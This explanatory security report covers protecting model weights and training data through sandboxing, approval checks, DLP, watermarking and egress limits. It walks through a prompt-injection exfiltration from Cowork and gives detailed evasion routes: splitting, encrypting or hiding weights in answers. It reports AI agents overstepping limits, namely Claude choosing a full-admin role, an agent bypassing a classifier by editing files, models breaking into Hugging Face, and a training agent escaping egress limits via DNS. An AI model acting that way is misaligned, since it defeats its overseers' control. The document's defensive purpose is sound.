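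Running the model locally removes the outside provider. Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla, an engineer, writes in a VentureBeat guest post that a MacBook with 64 GB of memory can often run a quantised 70-billion-parameter model at a usable speed. He also lists the drawbacks: model files that nobody has vetted, licences that may forbid commercial use, and no record of what employees did with the model. An AI developer can avoid most of these by serving its own model to staff from its own servers. However, planted text works the same way wherever the model runs. A model small enough for a laptop may also be easier to fool, although the evidence from Nakibly and Babo's test is weak because it included only one small model.

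### Limiting what the agent can do

Anthropic concluded that only restrictions outside the model would have stopped the phishing prompt, either by denying the agent access to the credentials or by blocking the upload at the network.

Administrators can give the agent its own account, with access to a single project and a token that expires. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The agent gets a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Limiting access this way takes constant administration because each new database or storage folder needs another permission, and administrators may be tempted to grant too much. An agent that can set permissions may also grant too much. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access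 to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control before an automatic check stopped it.

A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can use, whatever account it runs under. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write only in the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission requests by 84%. The agent can still read files elsewhere, so a company also has to block access to folders that contain credentials. Anthropic fixed three flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let code run before the developer had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a command in a repository's settings file could run as soon as the agent opened the folder.

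Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Machine-learning work is particularly hard to sandbox because training jobs run on remote clusters and the data is in shared storage. A full virtual machine isolates the agent more strictly, but it takes longer to start, and EDR on the laptop cannot monitor activity inside it. Administrators can collect logs from Anthropic's Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

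A network allowlist can let stolen data out even when it works as designed. Cowork could connect to Anthropic's servers because it cannot run without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list. Anthropic now intercepts this traffic and accepts only the session's own token. A company that allows GitHub or a cloud storage service has the same problem, since an attacker can open an account there too.

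### Asking before risky commands

Many agents ask the developer to approve commands, but people soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

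Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published this result when it was making the check the default, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they risked less than a real developer would. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an early version had an 81% miss rate in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because the agent could make risky changes by editing files, which bypassed the classifier. With help from the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic has since reduced the check's miss rate on purpose-built attacks from 12% to 7%.

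An automatic check therefore seems better than a tired developer at stopping obvious theft, though it uses some extra computing. It is still too unreliable to be the only barrier between an agent and a key that gives access to the weights.

### Would a ban work better?

Samsung was one of many companies that restricted AI tools in 2023. Apple limited ChatGPT and GitHub's Copilot, and JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly banned ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023).

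There is a stronger case for banning agents than for banning chatbots. A company can block an agent's program on a managed workstation, which keeps it from reading cloud keys there. If the company blocks a chatbot's website, employees can still ask the same question on their phones. Providing approved tools doesn't stop people from using unapproved ones either, since some of the people in Netskope's 47% had both kinds.

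The main objection to a ban is that it pushes people onto services the company cannot monitor. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study that found employees using personal AI accounts for work instead of waiting for official projects. Akamai reports that more than 90% of conversations on Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft's business version of Copilot run through company accounts, while people mostly use ChatGPT through personal ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people generally get the business products through their employer. Better evidence that people avoid inconvenient controls comes from Claude Code, where a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

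Samsung itself changed course in June 2026, when its Device eXperience division, which makes phones and appliances, began giving staff ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude after a trial with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. AI News notes that the version of ChatGPT the division chose includes controls on data and user access, which employees in 2023 did not have.

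These figures show that some employees ignore AI bans, but not that bans increase data loss, because none of them compares similar companies with and without a ban. Employees who ignore a ban might still use AI less often than they would with an approved tool, so the total amount of data leaving the company could fall.

For a company that develops models, a narrow ban on agents makes more sense than a general one. The company can bar agents that connect to outside services from any machine or session that can open weights or confidential grading instructions, and provide an approved service for other work. This is most inconvenient for researchers who want help sorting through thousands of training examples. They could use an in-house model in a sandbox with no outside connection, where a hijacked agent could still read the examples but could not send them anywhere.

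## Can software recognise weights or training data before or after they leave?

Some employees and automated jobs have to open weights and training data, so a company also needs to detect when either is leaving its systems. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can do this, but vendors designed it for documents, so it works much better on training data than on weights. After a theft, hidden marks and statistical comparisons can help the owner show where a model or dataset came from.

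### How DLP recognises data

Commercial DLP products combine pattern matching, trained classifiers and analysis in the vendor's cloud, according to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026). The table adds four other methods and shows whether each can recognise weights and training data.

| Method | How it works | Weights | Grading instructions and commissioned examples |
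|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Looks for text of a known form, such as nine digits near "social security" | Finds no text after the header | Finds personal data and keys, but not the rest |
| Exact matching | Compares hashes of outgoing files or records with stored ones | Matches only an unaltered copy | Matches single copied records |
| Document fingerprints | Hashes short overlapping runs of words | Has no words to hash | Matches copied passages, but not a rewritten version |
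| Trained classifiers | Learn from examples what a type of document looks like | Text classifiers have nothing to read | Can recognise a manual they have never seen, with some errors |
| Labels | Read a marking such as "confidential" | Work until the label is lost | Work until the label is lost |
| Origin records | Log where a file came from and pass this on to its copies | Work while the trail is unbroken | Work while the trail is unbroken |

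Document fingerprinting can find a protected passage inside a new file. The software cuts a protected document, such as a grading manual, into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores a hash of each. If an outgoing file contains enough of the same runs, the software raises an alert. This might have caught Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who pasted confidential text into notes and turned them into PDFs, because the words stayed the same. It would not catch someone who had a chatbot reword the manual first.

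A label inside a document survives renaming the file, but a tag that exists only in the company's storage system does not follow a downloaded copy. Microsoft's DLP software for Windows reads labels and other metadata in more than 100 file types, according to Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention*.

Origin records suit weights better than the other methods because the software doesn't need to interpret the file's contents. It records which files each program opens and writes. If a program reads a checkpoint and then writes an archive, the archive inherits the checkpoint's origin. Cyberhaven's *How AI Companies Can Use Data Lineage To Stop IP Theft* (2025) claims that its product can follow a file through zipping and renaming, but gives no test results. Tracking also stops when a file reaches a machine without the software. Unless someone writes exceptions, harmless files would also inherit the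 weights' origin, such as the hundreds of score files a script may write after reading the weights to evaluate a model.

### Weights on their way out

Cyberhaven gives the example of a scientist who downloads a multi-gigabyte checkpoint, zips it, changes the extension to .txt and uploads it to a personal Google Drive account. DLP products can often recognise files despite such changes. Many file formats start with characteristic bytes, and Palo Alto Networks' *File Size and File Type Properties for Enterprise DLP* describes using these to identify renamed files. Broadcom's Symantec DLP opens archives and checks the files inside.

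File size is a bigger obstacle. On a device, Symantec DLP by default ignores any file over 30 MB, even one inside an archive, according to Broadcom's *Maximum Size for File Processing in DLP*. Administrators can raise the limit, but scanning larger files takes more computing resources. Cisco scans only the first 50 MB of a file's text and suggests customers consider blocking anything larger. For some channels, Forcepoint's *File Size Limits* says the company's software checks files over 100 MB only by name, size and a fingerprint of the first and last 5 MB, which must match completely. A thief could avoid a fingerprint match by renaming one layer in the file's header.

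A thief could also cut 140 GB of weights into 5,600 pieces of 25 MB. Each piece would be small enough to scan, but the software would find no text in it.

Comparing hashes doesn't help much either. Suppose a tiny model has four weights, 0.12, −0.31, 0.68 and −0.49, stored at 16 bits each. The table shows the bytes in hexadecimal, with their sum as a toy hash.

| What leaves | Bytes | Toy hash | What the thief ends up with |
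|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | 2F AE B4 F6 39 71 B7 D7 | 1215 | The exact weights |
| A 4-bit copy with a shared scale of 0.1 | 2E 66 1D 7B | 300 | 0.1, −0.3, 0.7, −0.5 |
| Two halves | 2F AE B4 F6 and 39 71 B7 D7 | 647 and 568 | The exact weights, after joining the halves |
| An encrypted copy | B3 AD 55 AE 7E CB 9A B1 | 1271 | The exact weights, after decryption |

None of the altered copies has the original's hash. A real hash is even more sensitive, because changing a single bit gives an unrelated result. A company could store hashes of many small blocks as well as the whole file, which would catch the two halves if the software could find where each block begins. It could also hash its own 4-bit version in advance, but a thief who chose a scale of 0.101 would produce different bytes. No stored hash can match a copy encrypted with a key that only the thief has.

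Software can recognise some model files by their contents. Safetensors files have a recognisable header, and files in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, start with the letters "GGUF". Ordinary 16-bit weights also have a statistical pattern, because most are small numbers and the first byte of each takes relatively few values. Encryption hides all of these signs. Encrypted files look random, as do videos and zip files, so a rule against random-looking files would block a lot of normal work.

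File type and size rules are easier to set up, but products limit what these rules can do. The size rules in Palo Alto Networks' software accept values only up to 100 MB, so they cannot distinguish a 200 MB video from a 47 GB model. Microsoft plans to limit new device rules to a fixed list of file extensions from mid-December 2026, according to its *Endpoint Data Loss Prevention now supports a pre‑curated file extension list*. Existing rules will keep working, but a company that wants a new rule for safetensors files would need to check that the extension is on the list. Splitting a file can get it past a size rule, but this is harder when the software counts how much each person sends in a day.

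A company can also watch who reads the weights, which happens before any disguise. Even if the thief later shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, the original read still covers all 140 GB. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends three checks on a model registry, the store where a company keeps its models:

- downloads much larger than someone would need to look up a model's details
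- unauthorised changes that move a test model into production, where it may be easier to steal
- a jump in outgoing traffic soon after the same user has opened a large amount of registry data

Automated jobs read full sets of weights all day, so the software needs a list of the accounts that normally do this and the machines that receive the files. These checks miss an attacker who takes the weights from an inference server that has already loaded them.

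### Training data is easier to recognise

Training data contains text, so every method in the first table applies to it. Independent researchers have tested the tools that look for personal data, and the results vary widely by type of data.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) examined 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, a dataset researchers use to train document classifiers. Larson and Leach tested four detectors on 1,773 hand-checked documents. Of the documents containing a US social security number, Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio found 97%, Google's DLP service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. Seven of the eleven types of personal data in the study could not be detected by any of the four, and none of them distinguished a home address from an office one. Larson and Leach judged the detectors unsuitable and relied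 on manual checking instead.

Personal data is easiest to recognise when it has a regular format. Presidio found every email address in the tests in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), but only 52% to 62% of locations. In *REDACT* (2026), it found only 2% of partial mentions of personal data and 7% of obfuscated ones, so a thief who altered the format would probably get most of the data past Presidio.

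Tools also often misjudge which data is sensitive. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, tested Google's service and Presidio on 2,061 columns from real tables. Each found a little over 60% of the sensitive columns, and nearly half the columns it flagged were not sensitive. A language model that first predicted the type of data and then used the whole table as context found 94%, and 73% of the columns it flagged were sensitive. It took about 1.6 seconds per column, ten times as long as Google's service.

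Tests disagree partly because of the answers researchers count as correct. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found that a widely used test set labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. A detector that ignored the code would score lower on that test, but ignoring such codes would prevent false alarms at work.

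These weaknesses matter less when someone takes a large amount of data. About 4% of the pages that Larson and Leach studied contained sensitive personal data. If a thief took 100 pages at random, a detector that recognised only half of the sensitive ones would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one. The same detector would probably miss a grading manual, which may contain no personal data.

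Exact matching and fingerprints are better for grading manuals and commissioned examples, because the company has the originals and can index them. The software should standardise spacing and capitalisation before it computes the hashes, and it should skip answers as short as "yes", which would match thousands of unrelated messages. If the software analyses documents in the vendor's cloud, the company has to send the vendor its confidential material, which is the kind of exposure it wanted to prevent.

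There is less evidence about complete products. Hafa, in *DLP Review*, tried six over a month and judged two of their built-in classifiers ineffective. One could not tell confidential files from ordinary ones, and the other rated risky emails as low severity. The comparison counts features and gives no detection rates, and the site that published it puts its own customers at the top of some lists. No public independent test appears to measure how often any commercial DLP product catches model weights.

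### Control UEM-11

In the AI Controls Matrix, control UEM-11 requires companies to set up DLP on managed devices in line with a risk assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance advises model developers to install it on every device their teams use and to define at least three categories: training data, proprietary model files, and API keys and other secrets. The rules then depend on how the data might leave:

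- **USB drives and discs:** block copying or raise an alert, unless the company has authorised that device or user.
- **Browser uploads:** apply the same rule to machines used for model development.
- **Email and messaging:** look for keywords or fingerprints of company data, then block the message, or warn the sender and log it.

The rules for USB drives and browsers suit weights because those rules can work without recognising the file. For example, a workstation that blocks all writes to USB drives blocks weights even if they have been quantised or encrypted. The email rule is mainly useful for training data, since most email systems reject attachments larger than a few tens of megabytes.

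The guidance does not explain how software should recognise a "proprietary model file". A company therefore has to choose between crude rules about size and file type, which also block harmless files, and content rules that a thief can evade. It could apply the crude rules only to machines with access to weights, so that they inconvenience fewer people.

The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends reviewing DLP logs regularly. A person or team with many blocked transfers may not know the rules, or may be planning a theft. Looking at several events together helps because a single blocked upload is usually a mistake.

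Data loss prevention (DLP) software monitors employees as well as files. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to carry out a privacy impact assessment before turning it on for sensitive or regulated data, particularly where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or a similar law applies. The assessment would cover what the software records, who can read those records and how long the company keeps them. These choices also affect security, because a log that stores the text that triggered each alert gradually accumulates the company's most sensitive passages.

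Companies that share data should also agree on the categories and tell each other about alerts. If a labelling firm's software treats grading instructions as ordinary documents, the developer's rules cannot protect the firm's copy.

### Why most alerts are false

Thefts are rare and ordinary transfers are common, so even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms:

share of alerts that are real = (thefts × detection rate) ÷ (thefts × detection rate + harmless transfers × false-alarm rate)

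Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 transfers a day on 250 working days a year, and one of those 2.5 million transfers is a theft. The table compares two detectors, which check every transfer, with a rule that checks only large transfers from machines that can open weights. Hsu and Berlin compared detectors at the 0.1% false-alarm rate used here, although they measured it on chatbot conversations. The other figures are assumptions.

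| | All transfers, accurate detector | All transfers, weaker detector | Large transfers from machines with access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers checked a year | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 | 10,000 |
| Thefts among them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of detecting the theft | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| False alarms a year | 2,500 | 25,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 140 |

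The accurate detector raises ten false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they would take one analyst less than two hours, which most companies could spare. The greater risk is that an analyst who has dismissed 2,000 harmless alerts will dismiss the real one too. The narrow rule is more likely to miss the theft, and it can't detect a theft from any other machine. But it raises only about two alerts a week, so somebody can investigate each one properly.

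False-alarm rates may be higher than these in practice. *Argus* (2025) describes a test of tools that search code for passwords and keys. On ten popular GitHub repositories, TruffleHog raised 370 false alarms and Gitleaks raised 635.

Combining evidence from many events can reduce false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests ways to detect weights hidden in a model's answers. An alarm triggered by single tokens went off on nearly every harmless series of answers, while one that pooled evidence across answers went off on none.

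### Tracing a stolen model

If a suspicious model appears, its owner may want to prove where it came from and find out which copy leaked. A watermark is a hidden mark that the owner adds to the weights in advance. Brown and colleagues tested one that records in 128 bits when a copy was made and which data centre or server it belonged to. It works as follows:

1. The owner adds spare bits to the 128, so that a reader can later correct some errors.
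2. The software picks weights at random from one layer and moves each slightly up or down in a secret pattern that encodes the bits.
3. It adjusts the pattern to avoid the direction in which a step of further training would push the weights.
4. To read the mark, the owner compares the suspect weights with the secret pattern.

Each weight moves by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen. With a million weights, each moves by 0.6% of the standard deviation. The owner can still find the pattern because the shifts add up in proportion to R, while random variation grows only with √R.

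Computing the watermark took 0.1 seconds on one GPU once the weights and data were loaded. After the researchers trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the spare bits were enough to recover all 128 original bits. They marked only one layer and assumed that other layers would behave similarly.

A determined thief would probably alter the model more than Brown and colleagues did in this test, which did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. In the same paper, they trained a heavily compressed model on a billion tokens to restore it, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. It is unknown whether the watermark would survive both the compression and that much training. Even so, the watermark costs so little that a company has good reason to add it, although every marked copy has different bytes and so needs its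 own hash to check for tampering.

Watermarks can also identify a customer who leaks a model, as one of Mistral's customers did in 2024. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) train a set of small additions to the weights once and merge a different combination into each customer's copy. When the owner enters a secret phrase, the additions steer the model towards particular experts, and the choice of experts reveals the customer's code. A code with eight positions and six options for each would need only 48 additions, yet could in theory distinguish 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, copies. In practice the owner would use fewer codes, chosen so that up to a certain number of customers could average their copies to blur the marks and still be identified.

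In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer up to 100% of the time with access to the weights, and at least 98.8% of the time from the model's next-word probabilities. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, report nearly 100% for a similar method that needs only ordinary questions and answers. According to *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted marks survived quantisation and, mostly, further training. The designers of each method ran its tests, and a thief may try something they didn't think of.

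An owner who planted no marker in a model can still look for a fingerprint, a property the model already has. *SELF* (2025) computes one from the weights of the model's attention layers. This fingerprint still matched after the model was fine-tuned, had some of its weights removed or was merged with another model. *FNF* (2026) compares which groups of neurons respond together. It is designed to detect when developers copy a model, add layers, train it a little and present the result as their own.

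Unrelated models can have similar fingerprints, so one can be mistaken for a copy of another. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, examined an earlier method that compares models' internal responses to the same 200 prompts. It treats models that score below 0.5 as unrelated, but every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. Part of the cause was the similarity measure, which gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. With a corrected measure, the random numbers scored 0.001, but the unrelated models still looked similar, probably because they had learned from similar data. One small Qwen model resembled a larger Qwen model more than it resembled its own fine-tuned version.

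Tang and colleagues measure how a model's internal response changes from layer to layer. They report that these changes distinguish related models from unrelated ones, even after fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. A court should still ask how often any such method gives a false match, especially between models from the same company.

A fingerprint can show that a suspect model descends from the owner's, but every copy of the owner's model has the same fingerprint, so only a watermark can trace a stolen copy to a particular server or customer. Both methods require access to the suspect model, or at least to its answers, so neither helps against an intelligence agency that runs the stolen copy in private.

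### Marker records and proof of dataset use

Training data can carry hidden marks too. A marker record is an invented entry that looks like the rest of the data, such as a commissioned answer about a botanist who never existed. If the botanist appears on a public website, the data has leaked. If the company puts a different botanist in each supplier's copy, it can also tell whose copy leaked. Some markers can alert the company by themselves. For example, the data could include an email address that appears nowhere else, and any message to that address would show that someone was using the data.

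The company has to keep the list of markers secret. It also has to remove the markers before training its own models, or those models will learn false facts. A thief who compares copies from two suppliers may spot the entries that differ.

Markers can help show that a rival trained a model on the data, which is otherwise hard to prove. A model may predict a passage well because its training data included that passage or merely similar text. Zhang, Das and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that the false positive rate of most tests is unknown, because nobody can retrain the suspect model without the data for comparison.

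Choosing the marker at random solves this problem. Suppose the company writes 100 equally plausible versions of the botanist's story, each with a different birthplace, and plants one at random. Later it checks which version the suspect model assigns the highest probability. If the model never saw the data, the planted version has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, and two independent markers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both ranking first. Wei, Wang and Jia used this kind of test in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024).

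Developers often remove duplicates and odd strings from their training data, which may also remove the markers. Cui, Wei and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025). They wrote varied, natural-sounding passages about invented things and checked whether a model trained on them could answer questions about those things. The check also works on a service that returns answers without probabilities.

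Even a very strong result shows only that the model learned from the marked data. The rival may have stolen the data, but could also have bought it from a supplier who sold the same work twice, or collected it from the web after someone else leaked it. The company would need access logs or different markers for each supplier to find out how the rival got it.

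## How much do limits on outgoing traffic slow a theft of weights?

Data loss prevention (DLP) software has trouble detecting weights because a thief can encrypt, rename or split the files. An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time, avoids this problem because it only counts bytes, and the thief still has to move the disguised files out of the network.

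### Turning size into time

To enforce a limit, a company puts the machines that hold weights on a network with few exits and sends all outgoing traffic through gateways that measure it. The table shows how long a thief would need to transfer three assets out of the network if they could use the whole allowance. The 3.6 TB file is a model of GPT-4's reported size, stored at 16 bits per weight.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | 3.6 TB of weights | The same weights at 1/32 of the size (112.5 GB) | 100,000 commissioned examples (300 MB) |
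|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 48 minutes | 90 seconds | A quarter of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.3 days | 2.5 hours | 24 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 333 days | 10 days | 40 minutes |

A limit on outgoing traffic protects weights only if the company stops the transfer before a usable copy has left. A company that needs a day to react would have to limit outgoing traffic to less than about 10 megabits per second to prevent the 112.5 GB copy from leaving in full. No practical limit protects the commissioned examples.

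The limit also has to cover the network's total traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the 3.6 TB model, each server would send only 360 MB, which might not look unusual.

Some legitimate transfers are as large as the transfer a thief would make. A company that opens a new data centre has to send it a complete set of weights, so it needs a separate, approved route, preferably with a fixed destination and sign-off from a second person.

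Answers sent to customers are a bigger problem. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out about 278 megabits per second. A thief who could replace all of that traffic with weights would have all 3.6 TB in 29 hours. The company therefore also has to check that outgoing traffic consists of answers. The thief then has to hide the weights inside the answers, which slows the theft considerably. Brown and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, with also suggesting that the company compress answers before sending them, so that it can set a lower limit on outgoing traffic.

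### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic (egress limits) to protect its model weights. It called them "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other new controls, many of which other security-conscious companies already used. Its security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. The company expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems. It gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

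Anthropic says that setting the limits also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. The company described the limits as preparation for keeping weights on airgapped networks, which have no outside connection, if that became necessary. In 2026 Anthropic added a default block on outgoing traffic, which restricts where data can go. A company with such a block still needs egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave, because a thief may be able to use a permitted destination.

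OpenAI has gone further in cutting training off from the internet, mainly to contain its own models after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, describes network controls designed so that one compromised job or supporting service cannot reach the internet by itself. The broader security work was expensive and delayed research, and many jobs involving Astra, a model then in development, were still paused at the time. In October the company announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026).

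Teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continually test the sandboxes and network boundaries that the company strengthened after the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains this arrangement, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it.

On 20 September, an agent in training got around limits on outgoing traffic by exploiting a wrong setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI's policy had been to pause a job if staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert.

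The agent had only limited access and was not stealing weights. But two and a half hours is enough to copy 11 TB over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection, or 11 GB over one limited to 10 megabits per second. OpenAI has since added an automatic stop that triggers when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or program, not counting the time taken to decide to give the order.

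Disconnecting training from the internet does not protect weights that are already in service. A model that answers customers has to be online, and the models OpenAI gives its own staff can reach the internet and the company's source code.

### Estimating the time a theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimated how long a theft from an inference server would take. They assume that the attacker already controls the server but can send data out only by hiding it in answers to accounts the attacker also controls. Two formulas give the result:

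days = size × compression fraction ÷ (bits per account per day × accounts × hidden share)

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

The compression fraction is 1 for a full-size copy and 1/32 for the smallest copy they consider. The hidden share is the part of each answer that can carry stolen data. For a model like GPT-4 they use these figures:

- **Size:** 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each.
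- **Accounts:** 200,000, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users.
- **Hidden share:** 0.1.
- **Daily chance of detection:** 0.001.

An account that receives ten pages of text a day gets 240,000 bits. A full-size theft therefore takes 2.88 × 10¹³ ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days. Its chance of success is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A theft 1/32 of that size takes about 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time.

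The table applies the same formulas to services that send more than text.

| What each account receives daily | Full size | Chance of success | 1/32 of the size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
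| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

One image a day makes the theft 51 times faster, a larger effect than compressing the weights 32-fold. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from the software that produces images and speech, with a limited connection between them. The servers holding the language model's weights would then send out little more than text. This doesn't work for a model that generates the images or speech itself.

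Speed also matters because stolen weights go out of date. A theft that takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, would be pointless, but if one of the best closed models were stolen over 188 days, it might still be ahead of open-weight models when the theft finished.

### How small a useful copy can be

The 188-day estimate holds only if a copy 1/32 the size of the original is still useful. Brown and colleagues compressed two small Alibaba models, then trained them further to recover some of the lost ability. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

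| Model | Bits per weight | Share of 16-bit size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 1/8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 1/14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 1/28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 1/5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 1/7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 1/11 | 48.5 |

The labels in the paper's table appear to be reversed, since "low compression" is beside the results for the fewest bits. The order here follows the paper's text, which reports a drop of 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. The paper calls that 16-fold compression, but 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14.

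At 1.15 bits, the smaller model did almost as well on the exam as the original, while an ordinary quantisation method scored no better than guessing at that size. However, the exam understates the damage, as the compressed model's average error in predicting web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, equivalent to a 50% increase in perplexity.

The larger model lost more, dropping 5 points at about three bits and 22 points at 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of extra training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so it might have recovered further with more. These results still don't show that a leading model could shrink 14-fold without much loss.

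A copy at 1/32 of the size has half a bit per weight, slightly less than the lowest level in the tests, where the smaller model had already lost 8 points. At 1.15 bits per weight, stealing the GPT-4-sized model through text would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time. If the company already serves the model at 4 bits per weight to save money, the thief could copy it without compressing it further, which would take 1,500 days and succeed 22% of the time.

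Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, might shrink 160-fold, from 140 GB to 875 MB. They based this estimate only on reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. They did not have the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked.

The low error at 0.1 bits per weight may make weights look more compressible than they are. If weights were independent and normally distributed, the best possible method at that rate would leave 87% of the error from replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have some structure that compression can use, but the low error may partly reflect that larger models tend to have smaller weights, which makes the errors smaller too.

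A company can do little to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this would lengthen a theft by only 3% to 10%. At most, the 188-day theft would take about 206 days.

They also tested a proposal to rearrange the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They found a mathematical way to undo the rearrangement and recovered a working layer with few resources, although recovering the whole model at once was much harder. The watermark they tested needs fewer resources and is more reliable, but it only helps trace a copy after the theft.

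### How much depends on the assumptions

The chance of detection is the least certain input. At 0.1% a day, half of all attacks would still be undetected after 693 days. This fits RAND's statement that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, but an intruder who sends data to 200,000 accounts every day may be easier to notice. The table shows how higher detection rates would affect a theft at 1/32 of the size.

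| Daily chance of detection | Success through text (188 days) | Success through text and images (3.7 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 15% | 96% |
| 5% | Under 0.01% | 83% |

Better monitoring is therefore very effective against a theft through text. Against a theft through images, it has to work within days.

Brown and colleagues also keep the daily chance of detection constant, though they acknowledge that a busier attacker might be easier to catch. If the risk each day were instead proportional to the amount of stolen data sent that day, the chance of success would depend on the total amount sent, regardless of speed. With the same risk per bit as in the text-only case, a full-size theft through images would succeed only 0.2% of the time, compared with 89% in the original calculation. Compression would help as much as before, because the thief would have less to send.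 The actual chance of success is probably between these two figures, since a large image can hide more data than a page of text before anything looks odd.

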